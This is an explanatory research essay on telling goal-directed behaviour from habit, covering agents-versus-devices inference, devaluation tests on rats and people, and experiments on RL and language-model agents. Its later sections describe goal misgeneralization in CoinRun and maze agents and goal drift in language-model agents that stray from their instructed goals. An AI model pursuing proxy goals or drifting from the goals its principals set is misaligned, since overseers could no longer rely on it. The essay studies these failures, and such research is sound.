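MEG compares a goal with random choice, so a mouse that turns right out of habit can get the top score for pursuing cheese. One fix is to compare the goal with a rule such as "always turn right". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) made this kind of comparison six years before MEG, as a formal version of Dennett's stances. A device description maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs, while an agent description names a function that the system optimizes. Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system fits both kinds of description, so they ask how probable it is, for a given observer, that the system is an agent rather than a device.

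### Two ways to predict the same moves

In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a system moves around a grid that contains walls and four colored balloons. A device rule picks the next move based on the last move and what is in the square ahead. There are four possible last moves and six kinds of square (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons), which makes 24 contexts. With four moves available in each, there are $4^{24}$ rules, or about 280 trillion, that always make the same move in the same context. Rules can also be unreliable, so Orseau and colleagues give each context its own probabilities for the four moves and treat all such probabilities as equally likely in advance. If the system has been in a context $N$ times and made a certain move on $n$ of them, the average over all these rules predicts that move with probability $(n+1)/(N+4)$. The first time the system is in a context,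 every move has probability 1/4. If it then keeps making the same move there, that move's predicted probability rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on.

The agent description averages over four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a planning algorithm finds the best moves from every square. The model agent makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$. Every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance.

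This gives two probabilities for the recorded moves, $M_d$ for devices and $M_g$ for agents. Orseau and colleagues give the two descriptions equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule reduces to

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The mouse example shows how this improves on MEG. Suppose the cheese is on the right in all 20 trials and the mouse turns right every time. With two possible moves, the device description predicts the first right turn with probability 1/2, the second with 2/3, the third with 3/4, and so on, which gives a product of 1/21 over the 20 trials. If getting the cheese is the only goal considered, the agent description also gives 1/21. The odds are even, which seems right because the record doesn't distinguish the habit from the goal. If the cheese is instead on the left in ten of the trials and the mouse still always turns right, the device description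 still gives 1/21, but the agent description gives about 1 in 3.9 million, so the odds favor the habit by about 185,000 to 1.

### Balloons, circles and walls

Orseau and colleagues report each probability as its negative natural logarithm, in units called nats, so a lower figure means the description predicted the moves better. When the system goes straight to the magenta balloon, the figure is 18.16 nats if the system is described as a device and 11.31 if it is described as an agent. The difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 ($e^{6.85} \approx 940$) that it is an agent.

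| Trajectory | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

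The odds come from the paper's likelihoods. For wall-following, its printed posterior implies odds of only about 30 million to 1, which doesn't match those likelihoods, but both figures strongly favor the device explanation.

A device description explains the circles easily because a tight loop of four moves uses only four contexts. Over 25 moves, the formula gives about 18.1 nats for such a loop, close to the reported figure. Random guessing would give 34.7 nats, and the agent description does worse than that.

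On the slow route, the system took 66 moves to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. Part of the reason must be that their devices are limited, since a device that sees only the square ahead can't turn left at one corner and right at another that looks the same.

Of the simple rules in the set, wall-following looks most like the pursuit of a goal. Orseau and colleagues note that the system may seem to want to avoid walls, until we notice the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The experiment didn't test avoiding walls because it wasn't one of the four goals. That goal would probably have explained the behavior poorly, since a system that wanted to avoid walls would not keep walking up to them.

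### A system that changes its goal

In one more trajectory, the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Explaining this path takes 64.49 nats if the system is a device and 92.14 if it is an agent with a single fixed goal, because the path is a very bad way to reach any one balloon. The odds are therefore about a trillion to 1 in favor of the device. If the agent can switch goals, however, the explanation takes only 30.30 nats, and the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 in favor of the agent.

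So whether the same moves count in the denominator of coverage depends on which goal models the researcher allows. Suppose she has identified the green balloon as an objective but not the other one. If she allows goal switching, the whole trip counts as goal-directed, and her objective explains only the second leg. If she doesn't, the trip is attributed to a device and drops out of the denominator, so the objective she missed no longer lowers coverage. If the rest of her record consists of direct trips to the green balloon, she will report 100% coverage.

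The model penalizes each change of goal, because free changes could make any behavior too easy to explain. At move $t$, the probability of a switch is $1/(t+1)$, and the new goal is then picked from the list of four. A switch at move 30 lowers the log-likelihood by $\log 31 + \log 4 \approx 4.8$ nats. A random guess among four moves lowers it by about 1.4 nats, so the new goal has to explain at least four moves before it is worth supposing. If the agent never switches, allowing for switches lowers the log-likelihood by at most $\log(t+1)$, or 3.4 nats by move 30, so a researcher who is unsure whether an agent changes goals loses little by allowing it.

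The switching model also gives a running probability for each goal, which helps classify individual moves. Early in this trajectory, the moves are evidence against the magenta balloon being the goal, but they don't yet distinguish among the other balloons. They look goal-directed without pointing to a particular goal, so a researcher who has identified only one of the candidates could attribute all of these moves to it.

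### No third option

Orseau and colleagues assume that either an agent or a device produced the record, "and nothing else". Under this assumption, the posterior probability of a device after 100 random moves is 92%, although the device description takes 141.64 nats and blind guessing would take only about 139. Neither description fits the moves well, but the device description fits slightly better. If we add blind guessing as a third hypothesis with the same prior as the others, it gets about 95% of the probability and the device about 5%.

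"Device" is therefore partly a leftover category. If the system had been heading for a warm corner of the grid with no balloon in it, all four goals might have predicted its moves badly, and the device description could have been the best fit only by comparison. This is a problem for measuring coverage, because an objective nobody has thought of is also likely to be missing from the list of goals. Before leaving a stretch of behavior out of the denominator, a researcher should check that some rule predicts it well in absolute terms, not just better than the goals she tried.

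### What the observer brings

The equal prior is an assumption, and it matters when the record is short. An observer who thought devices were a thousand times more common than agents would give roughly even odds that an agent made the trip to the magenta balloon. For wall-following, however, no sensible prior would make the agent description plausible.

People seem to overestimate how goal-directed behavior is. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), 264 adults saw a map on which someone took the shortest route between work and home, either twice or eight times, before a shortcut opened. The person would take the shortcut, according to 94% of those who had seen two trips and 86% of those who had seen eight. The paper compares this with a virtual maze experiment in which, after nine repetitions, most participants missed half of the shortcuts that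 opened up. Observers do allow for habits, but probably not enough. They were predicting a person, though, and might attribute goals less readily to a triangle in a grid. Still, a researcher who decides by eye which of an AI system's actions are goal-directed may well share the bias, and would then count too many actions in her denominator.

The range of device rules allowed matters even more than the prior. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in all 20 trials, with the cheese on each side ten times. If device rules can't depend on where the cheese is, the odds favor the agent description by about 185,000 to 1. If they can, a device can follow a two-line table that sends the mouse left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. Each line gets a probability of 1/11 over its ten trials, so the device description gives 1/121 against the agent description's 1/21, and the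 odds for the same behavior shrink to about 6 to 1.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to choose a range of devices, at a price. They measure how likely a policy is to turn up if we draw a reward function at random and optimize it, and divide this by how likely it is to turn up if we draw a policy at random:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward, then optimize})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}$$

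An environment with ten states and four actions has about a million policies, so each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn at random. "Always take action A" is no more likely than a policy with no pattern. Because a simple rule gets no credit for being simple, the measure compares goals with chance, as MEG does, rather than with rules. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the device mixture in the 2018 paper "seems more elegant".

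Their version has the advantage that a classifier can estimate it. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both kinds of policy and assigns probability $p$ to the optimized kind, then $G = p/(1-p)$. In small environments, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed in one state, which optimized policies tended to do less. The results were worse for a simulated taxi. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the actions in trained taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which should have lowered the score, but the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Orseau and colleagues' method assigns this kind of looping behavior to a device.

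### Thermostats and go programs

Hand-picked lists of rules and goals are inadequate for a system more complicated than a triangle in a grid. Orseau and colleagues instead suggest weighting every possible description by its length, so that a device that takes $\ell$ bits to describe gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Goals can be weighted the same way. We can then check whether a rule or a goal gives the shorter account of the behavior, including the bits needed to specify whatever it fails to predict.

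In one of Dennett's examples, a falling stone could "want to reach the ground", but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already do that. His thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally long, so neither has an advantage. His mouse that follows the smell of cheese is in a similar position. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a long dispute over whether thermostats are agents. They think a theory of agency should cover thermostats even if the skeptics are right, because it is worth knowing in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent.

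Orseau and colleagues' example of a game-playing computer is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. This network picks a move directly from the current position, and it plays well even without the full program's search through future moves. It can be described either as a device, in which case it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, or as an agent, in which case "it wants to win at the game of go".

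The policy network counts as an agent even though it amounts to a large bundle of heuristics, so the comparison is between goals and short rules, not between planning and reacting. We leave a heuristic out of the denominator if we can state it briefly, like wall-following, and include it if it is complicated and serves some goal well. A psychologist who requires the agent to represent the outcome it wants would classify many of these cases differently.

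One objection is that "it wants to win" predicts such a network well only against ordinary opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an AI trained to exploit KataGo, another go program. It won all 1,048 games against a KataGo network that examined only one position per move, which amounts to playing without search. It still won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. A player that wants to win can still lose, but a single error rate can't describe one that is superhuman in most games and loses almost all of these. The goal is still far shorter than the list of weights, so the agent description is probably still better overall. But the goal leaves some behavior unexplained, and anyone measuring how much it explains has to decide whether to include those moves in the denominator.

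### How far description length can go

McGregor and colleagues have since proved a result that counts against simpler tests of agency. They attribute to a system beliefs about its environment and the goal of making some success event happen at least once. For any deterministic behavior, some combination of goal and beliefs makes that behavior the only optimal one. The construction resembles Shah's in that the system believes any other behavior would make success impossible. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for telling agents apart by their behavior, and name the 2018 method as one that has to overcome it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, adds that the method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

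Description length partly meets the challenge, because a complexity penalty gives little weight to a goal like "do exactly this". We can therefore still ask whether a short goal fits, although the theorem rules out asking whether some goal does. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework can't say which attributions are better than others. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with having beliefs and goals instead of comparing predictions, which removes the need for a rival class of devices. But consistency may be too easy to meet, since McGregor and colleagues report that the conditions for a related interpretation, of a system as a Bayesian reasoner, are fairly weak.

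Orseau and colleagues point out that description length has its own difficulty. If the devices include every computer program, one of those programs is a planner with a goal written into it. The device description then never exceeds the agent description by more than the length of the planner, however long the record grows. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes programs for long running times, which puts devices that plan at a disadvantage. But the agent description isn't penalized for planning, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they show how much the verdict on a borderline case like the thermostat depends on how the penalties are set.

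Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper problem. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions, and ask which split is simplest. Three absurd ones are always about as short as any:

- a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
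- a planner that grabs the most immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does
- a planner that seeks the least immediate reward, with that same reward function turned negative

The first is effectively a device, and the second repeats Shah's construction. If we reverse both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation, we get one of similar length with the opposite goal. Length alone therefore can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese and is good at getting it from a mouse that hates cheese and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. Length also depends on the programming language, since we could always invent one in which our favorite explanation is a single character.

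Orseau and colleagues avoid most of this in their grid by fixing the planner and the list of goals in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann would call these choices normative assumptions, which nobody can deduce from observation alone. But because $\varepsilon$ can be as high as 1, the hypothesis that a mouse with two available moves wants cheese gets the same 1/21 whether the mouse reaches the cheese in all 20 trials or avoids it in all 20. Capping $\varepsilon$ at one half would fix that.

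More data can't replace assumptions when identifying an agent's goal. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments across many environments can in principle identify the goal if the agent maximizes its utility perfectly, generalizes perfectly and sees everything relevant, and if the experimenter can design the environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the first condition and show that when nobody knows how rational the agent is, watching it in every possible environment still doesn't determine its reward function.

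## Which tests separate goals from habits?

Habits and goals can produce the same behavior, so at some point researchers have to intervene to tell them apart. Animal psychologists, who reached this conclusion decades ago, define an action as goal-directed if it depends both on how much the agent values the outcome and on whether the action produces that outcome.

### Making the outcome worthless

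Adams and Dickinson published the standard test in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats got the lever back, they pressed it less than rats that had received the pellets and the injections at separate times. Experimenters can also devalue the pellets by letting a rat eat its fill just before the test.

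During the test, the lever delivers nothing. If it still delivered pellets, a rat with a pure habit would press, eat a pellet, find it disgusting and soon press less, because unpleasant consequences weaken habits too. This would happen even if the rat had never known that the lever produced pellets. Without pellets, the rat can't learn this way, so if it presses less than the control rats, it must be combining what it already knew about the lever giving pellets with what it already knew about pellets now being bad. The control group is essential because any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that does nothing.

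Adams showed in 1982 that the result of a devaluation test depends on how long the rats have trained. After moderate training, a rat presses the lever less for a devalued pellet, but after extensive training it keeps pressing for food that it would refuse to eat. A researcher therefore can't assume that lever pressing always belongs in the denominator, since with enough practice it can stop being goal-directed.

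### Five experiments on people

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same effect in people. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students wore electrodes on both wrists and had a pedal for each foot. A white square on the left of the screen meant a shock to the left wrist was coming, and the student could cancel it by pressing the left pedal within 750 milliseconds. Squares on the right worked the same way. One group practiced with two trials per square and the other with 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the student it would get no more shocks, and showed the squares again. They gave no shocks during this phase, but the students didn't know that.

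A student acting only to avoid shocks should ignore the square for the disconnected wrist and keep responding to the square for the connected one. Most students did roughly this. Compared with the end of training, pressing fell by an average of 74% for the disconnected wrist and 2% for the connected one. So most of the pressing depended on the threat of a shock, but a smaller share continued without it.

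Some of the remaining pressing may have been goal-directed rather than habitual. The students also rated how confident they were that no shock would follow, and the two groups averaged 86 and 83 out of 100. Someone who is 85% sure that a wrist is safe still has a good reason to press a pedal if pressing it carries no penalty.

The students who practiced more were not significantly less sensitive to the disconnection. De Wit and colleagues repeated the comparison with other tasks and much longer training:

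| Task | Shortest training | Longest training | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid shocks | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | 1.8 |
| Avoid loud noises | 4 trials per cue | 96 trials per cue | 0.7 |
| Earn pictures of coins | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | 4.0 |
| Earn snacks, New York | 1,897 presses | 8,642 presses | 4.0 |
| Earn snacks, Amsterdam | 2,105 presses | 11,407 presses | 3.7 |

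The last column shows how many times more probable the results are if extra training makes no difference to sensitivity than if it does. A value near 1 is uninformative, and the highest values here are moderate evidence of no difference. The noise experiment's results slightly favor an effect, but the people with 96 trials were, if anything, more sensitive than those with 48.

The snack experiments copied a study by Tricomi and colleagues, the only earlier one to have induced habits in people by overtraining. Participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they wanted no more. In New York, the group with one day of training then pressed 0.24 fewer times per second for that snack and 0.42 more for the other. The group with three days of training pressed 0.40 fewer times per second and 0.44 more. Both groups pressed according to what they wanted, although de Wit and colleagues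 note that they still pressed substantially for the unwanted snack.

Healthy people may form habits and override them when they have the chance to think. This points to a basic weakness of the test, which defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites. Someone who keeps pressing for a worthless outcome may have an unusually strong habit or unusually weak control over an ordinary one, and the presses look the same either way.

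Later experiments have had more success creating habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a mobile phone game, and people with more training became less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed, even though they had practiced more and won more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responding in a session of about an hour. Its first experiment excluded about half of the participants, and a later version excluded about 30%. Nobody has compared its measure with other habit tests or with habits in daily life. Repetition can probably create habits in people, but the number of repetitions is a poor guide to whether a habit has formed.

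### Breaking the link

An experimenter can also change what the action does while keeping the outcome's value the same. On an omission schedule, an animal gets food only if it stays away from something it has learned to approach. Some animals keep approaching. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk psychology won't go away*, argue that this can't be rational, because the food an animal earns by staying away revives its approach. An animal that understood the schedule would take the food as a reason to stay away.

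Heyes and Dickinson don't think any single experiment can settle whether an animal has beliefs and desires. They claim their criteria are useful in practice but not logically conclusive, since anyone can defend a belief attribution that a test has rejected by revising a background assumption. For example, a rat that presses a lever for pellets it has learned to dislike might expect today's pellets to be different. Experimenters can check the assumptions separately by offering the rat a pellet to see whether it eats it, or by asking people how much they want a snack, as de Wit and colleagues did.

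The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, is the most widely used alternative to devaluation in human studies. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the design. A player chooses option A or B and then arrives in room X or Y. Option A leads to X 70% of the time and to Y 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. In each room the player makes another choice, which may win money, and the chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

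Trials in which an unlikely transition leads to a win help distinguish planning from repetition. Suppose a player picks A, lands in Y by chance and wins. A player who repeats rewarded choices will pick A again. A player who plans will pick B, because B is more likely to lead to Y. Researchers call the first strategy model-free, because it uses no model of which choices lead where, and the second model-based. They often treat the two as stand-ins for habits and goals.

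Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulation in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that model-free strategies can look model-based under certain conditions. For example, a player might learn to pick A if wins have been coming in X, and B if they have been coming in Y. After an unlikely win in Y, this rule picks B, just as a planner would. But the player never considers where B leads, so the rule is a habit whose trigger includes recent history.

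One remedy is to reverse the odds occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to Y. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses such a task. After a reversal, a planner who notices it switches options, while a player following the rule keeps going to the wrong room. But a system trained on millions of reversals could presumably learn a longer rule that also accounts for the latest odds. A test of a heavily trained AI system therefore needs a kind of change that its training didn't include.

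Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning yields no more reward than habit in the original task. So someone who doesn't plan there may be able to, but see no reason to make the effort.

The two-step task and the devaluation test also agree less than they should if both measure goal-directed behavior. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which model-based learning correlated with sensitivity to devaluation and model-free learning did not. In the phone experiment, an exploratory analysis found that model-free learning correlated with goal-directed behavior and model-based learning did not. A researcher who uses the amount of goal-directed behavior as a denominator should therefore name the test, because another test could classify the same agent's behavior differently.

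### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe will stop the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. With probability 0.75 it moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

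$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two chances swap, and the mouse should choose left. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse moves the way it chose only a quarter of the time. If both things change at once, right is best again. A mouse that always goes right passes in that last case by luck, but it fails when only one thing changes.

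Kenton and colleagues require that the mouse know about the change. The mouse might find out through repeated trials in the new conditions, with the experimenter measuring its policy after it has finished learning. The rat experiments, by contrast, take care to prevent this learning. Given enough trials with the cheese on the left, a mouse that turns right out of habit will acquire the habit of turning left, and it will then count as having adapted. The definition separates a mouse from a rock well, but to separate a goal from a habit, it would also need to require that the mouse change its choice before it has practiced the new one.

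The weights of most trained networks are fixed after training, so these networks can't adapt to a hidden change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy generally isn't an agent but the training process is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They reason the same way about thermostats. If a heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

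They consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But both readings are extreme when we measure coverage. If we include the training process, almost everything a network learned to do for reward is goal-directed, whereas almost nothing the network does is goal-directed if we consider it alone, except where it can perceive the change and respond to it.

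### Testing an AI system

The rat experiment can be adapted to AI systems in four steps:

1. Choose an outcome and the behavior that seems to serve it, along with a comparison outcome that will stay as it is.
2. Change the value of the outcome, or the link between the behavior and the outcome, in a way that the system can detect.
3. Prevent the system from learning during the test.
4. Compare its choices before and after the change, and against the comparison outcome.

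Suppose a network plays a game with a hunger meter and a thirst meter. Cheese refills one and water the other, and the network gets a reward whenever a low meter goes up. To devalue cheese, we fill the hunger meter and leave the thirst meter low, much like feeding a rat before the test. Fixing the weights prevents most learning during the test. A network with a memory could still learn from the outcome, so in that case we also hide what happens when it reaches the food. Then we count its trips to the cheese and to the water. If it still goes to the cheese as often as before, it is probably acting out of habit.

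If the network stops going to the cheese when its hunger meter is full, the result is harder to interpret. Full meters may have been common in training, in which case the network could have learned "ignore cheese when the meter is full" as one more rule. A better test uses a combination the network never met in training, such as a new food that it has seen refill the meter but has never approached with the meter full.

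Suppose a coding assistant built on a language model backs up every file before editing it. The outcome is having a copy to go back to. We could devalue that outcome by mentioning that the whole project will be deleted as soon as the assistant has finished. Or we could break the link between the action and the outcome by showing the assistant tool documentation that says the backup command now writes an empty file. The model's weights stay fixed, but it can also learn from the text in front of it, so the command must return the same message as before, with no error for the model to react to. The comparison might be another precaution that still makes sense, such as running the project's tests after each edit.

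A problem with this experiment is that telling a model about a change gives it a new cue. If the instructions include the sentence "backups are no longer needed", the model may skip the backup because people usually skip backups after sentences like that, without considering what a backup is for. Rat experiments avoid this problem because the rats get sick away from the lever and receive no instructions about it. Experiments on people do not. In the coin experiment, de Wit and colleagues told participants about a stock market crash that made some coins worthless, and they suspect that instructions like these prompt goal-directed thinking and hide any habit.

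We can make it less likely that the model is only responding to wording by describing the outcome without naming the action, so that the model has to put two facts together. We can also add a control sentence that uses nearly the same words but has no bearing on the value, such as one saying that last year's project no longer needs backups. If the model drops its backups after the control sentence too, it is responding to the wording. A model that passes has at least connected the fact to the action, though a rich enough set of learned associations might make that connection too.

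Final objectives, which an agent wants for their own sake, cause a different problem. A rat's interest in pellets depends on its hunger and sense of taste, so an experimenter can reduce that interest without otherwise changing the rat. A final objective doesn't depend on anything we could change in this way. If a network's final objective is to collect coins, we can make coins worthless to it only by training it to want something else, and we would then be testing a different agent.

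An agent with a final objective, something it values for its own sake, can seem to act out of habit in a devaluation test. If you tell a man who loves old coins that they will no longer buy anything, he will go on collecting them. A researcher who concludes that he collects out of habit will wrongly leave his collecting out of her denominator, the total goal-directed behavior to be explained, and may miss an objective that nobody had identified. To tell whether it is a habit, she has to change which action gets him the coins. If the coins move to another shop, a collector will go there instead, while someone walking to the old shop out of habit will keep going to the old one, at least at first.

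### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran something close to a devaluation test on a network, though to answer a different question. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

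This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but appears to pursue moving right instead of the coin it was trained to reach. It may instead have learned a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles. The running belongs in the denominator only if moving right is a goal, in which case a researcher who knows only about the coin has missed an objective.

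Some evidence supports the habit explanation. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that only cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it.

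Langosco and colleagues made a stricter comparison, with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy, so the coin may have weakly attracted the agent.

To find out what the agent was heading for, they also built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going. This rules out reaching the wall as the agent's goal, but it doesn't show whether the agent has a goal or a habit, because an agent that wants to be as far right as possible and one that presses right out of habit would both go through.

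Langosco and colleagues trained the agent using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. The actor still moved past the point that the critic rated most highly. If the critic's estimate represents what the agent values, then the agent's behavior doesn't follow its values, which is what we would expect of a habit. But the actor may have a different objective from the critic, which is how Langosco and colleagues describe it.

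"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization using the comparison between agents and devices that classed wall-following as a device. The paper tests this definition in a small grid. A policy that went to the goal's old location took 14.1 nats to describe as an agent and 30 as a device, so it clearly counted as goal-directed. A policy that had memorized a route and moved at random when it started elsewhere took 72 nats as an agent and 69 as a device, so it was more likely a device. The paper does not apply the comparison to the CoinRun agent, and it says the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

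A better test would be a level in which the character must first go left to reach the right-hand end, for example to climb a ladder behind it. An agent whose goal is to reach the end should turn around, while one with a habit of moving right should keep jumping at the obstacle in front of it. But if the training levels never required a move to the left, an agent might fail only because it never learned to turn around. So the training levels should include some detours, and the test should use a kind that the agent hasn't seen.

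In another of their experiments, an agent steered a mouse through randomly generated mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. An agent that only moved up and right would get stuck in most mazes, so this one must be able to take detours, and there is a better case that it has a goal of its own than there is for the CoinRun agent. It could still be reacting to how each maze looks without considering where its moves lead.

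In a game with keys and chests, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless, and the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. The agent failed this devaluation test, but we can't conclude that collecting keys was a habit, because collecting keys may have become a goal in itself.

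The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game shows in a corner of the screen. Going there could not get it another key, so this behavior favors the cruder explanation that the agent was heading for things that looked like keys.

Changing the training fixes the original failure. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. These agents pass the test of moving the coin, but they may either want the coin or have a rule for approaching yellow discs. To find out which, we would have to make the coin worthless or change what touching it does.

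### Language models

Published devaluation tests on language models appear to be rare. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* cites psychologists' distinction between goal-directed and habitual behavior, but it measures how fully a model uses its abilities, and a model acting out of habit could score well if the habit happened to suit the task.

Arghal and colleagues, whose agent was also drawn to useless keys, came closest to testing the link. They took 300 grids, ten for each combination of size and obstacle density, and reflected them, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes left the task equally hard, but a reflection makes a path that went right go left, so a model with a habit of moving right would have done worse. They found no statistically significant difference on any measure, which counts against a habit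 like the CoinRun agent's.

The result doesn't rule out other habits. The goal square never lost its value, every move still did what its name implied, and the model saw the full altered grid. A rule such as "step toward the goal marker and go around walls" would still work after all four changes. A sharper test would redefine the moves in the instructions, so that "left" moves the agent up, although a mistake might then show only that the new meanings confuse the model.

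Overtraining has a loose parallel in experiments on goal drift, the tendency of a language model agent to stray over time from the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report* (2025), agents worked toward another goal before returning to their own. The longer this instrumental phase lasted, the further they strayed afterward, much as a rat with long training keeps pressing the lever.

But the goals the agents stated at the end also changed. When switching goals was the only pressure on them, the drifting agents almost always described a mixture of the two goals, and only GPT-4o mini ever named the competing goal alone. An agent acting only from habit should still name its original goal while its actions lag behind. So the goal itself seems to have shifted, unless the agents were just describing their recent actions. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could make the product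 of the instrumental phase useless for both goals, without commenting on the work, and see whether the agent keeps producing it.

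## How should errors and half-hearted effort be counted?

An agent that has a goal will still make moves that don't advance it. Suppose a mouse that wants cheese makes 100 moves in a maze. Eighty take it closer to the cheese and 20 don't. How much of its goal-directed behavior the cheese explains depends on why it made the other 20:

| Why the mouse made the 20 moves | Does the cheese explain them? | Are they goal-directed? | Coverage |
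|---|---|---|---|
| It thought the cheese was somewhere else | Yes | Yes | 100/100 = 100% |
| It was heading for the cheese but couldn't work out the route | Yes | Yes | 100/100 = 100% |
| It wasn't trying very hard and wandered | No | No | 80/80 = 100% |
| It wanted some water | No | Yes | 80/100 = 80% |
| It had learned to follow blue tiles, which used to lead to food | No | No | 80/80 = 100% |

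Only moves made for water lower coverage. A researcher who sees the 20 moves without knowing the reason could choose any of four explanations that would each give 100% coverage, so she needs evidence for the one she picks. If ten of the moves came from a false belief and ten were for water, the correct figure is 90%, but she will report 80% if she attributes all 20 to an unknown goal and 100% if she attributes them all to mistakes.

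Some of these placements are debatable. A mouse that slips on ice didn't choose to slip, so the slip belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator. A mouse that isn't trying hard may be saving energy, which is arguably a separate goal. If it counts as one, coverage is 80% again.

Low effort causes a further problem because it mostly consists of moves the agent doesn't make. If the mouse walks straight toward the cheese and lies down two squares short of it, every move it made served the goal, so coverage is 100%. To detect the missing moves, we have to compare what the agent achieved with what it could have achieved.

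### Performance as a share of ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues published in April 2025, makes this comparison. Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness, is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{able}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's average score on a task, and $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score of random play. $S_{\text{able}}$ is the highest average score that any policy with the agent's relevant abilities could get. A value of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than random play, and a negative value means it does worse.

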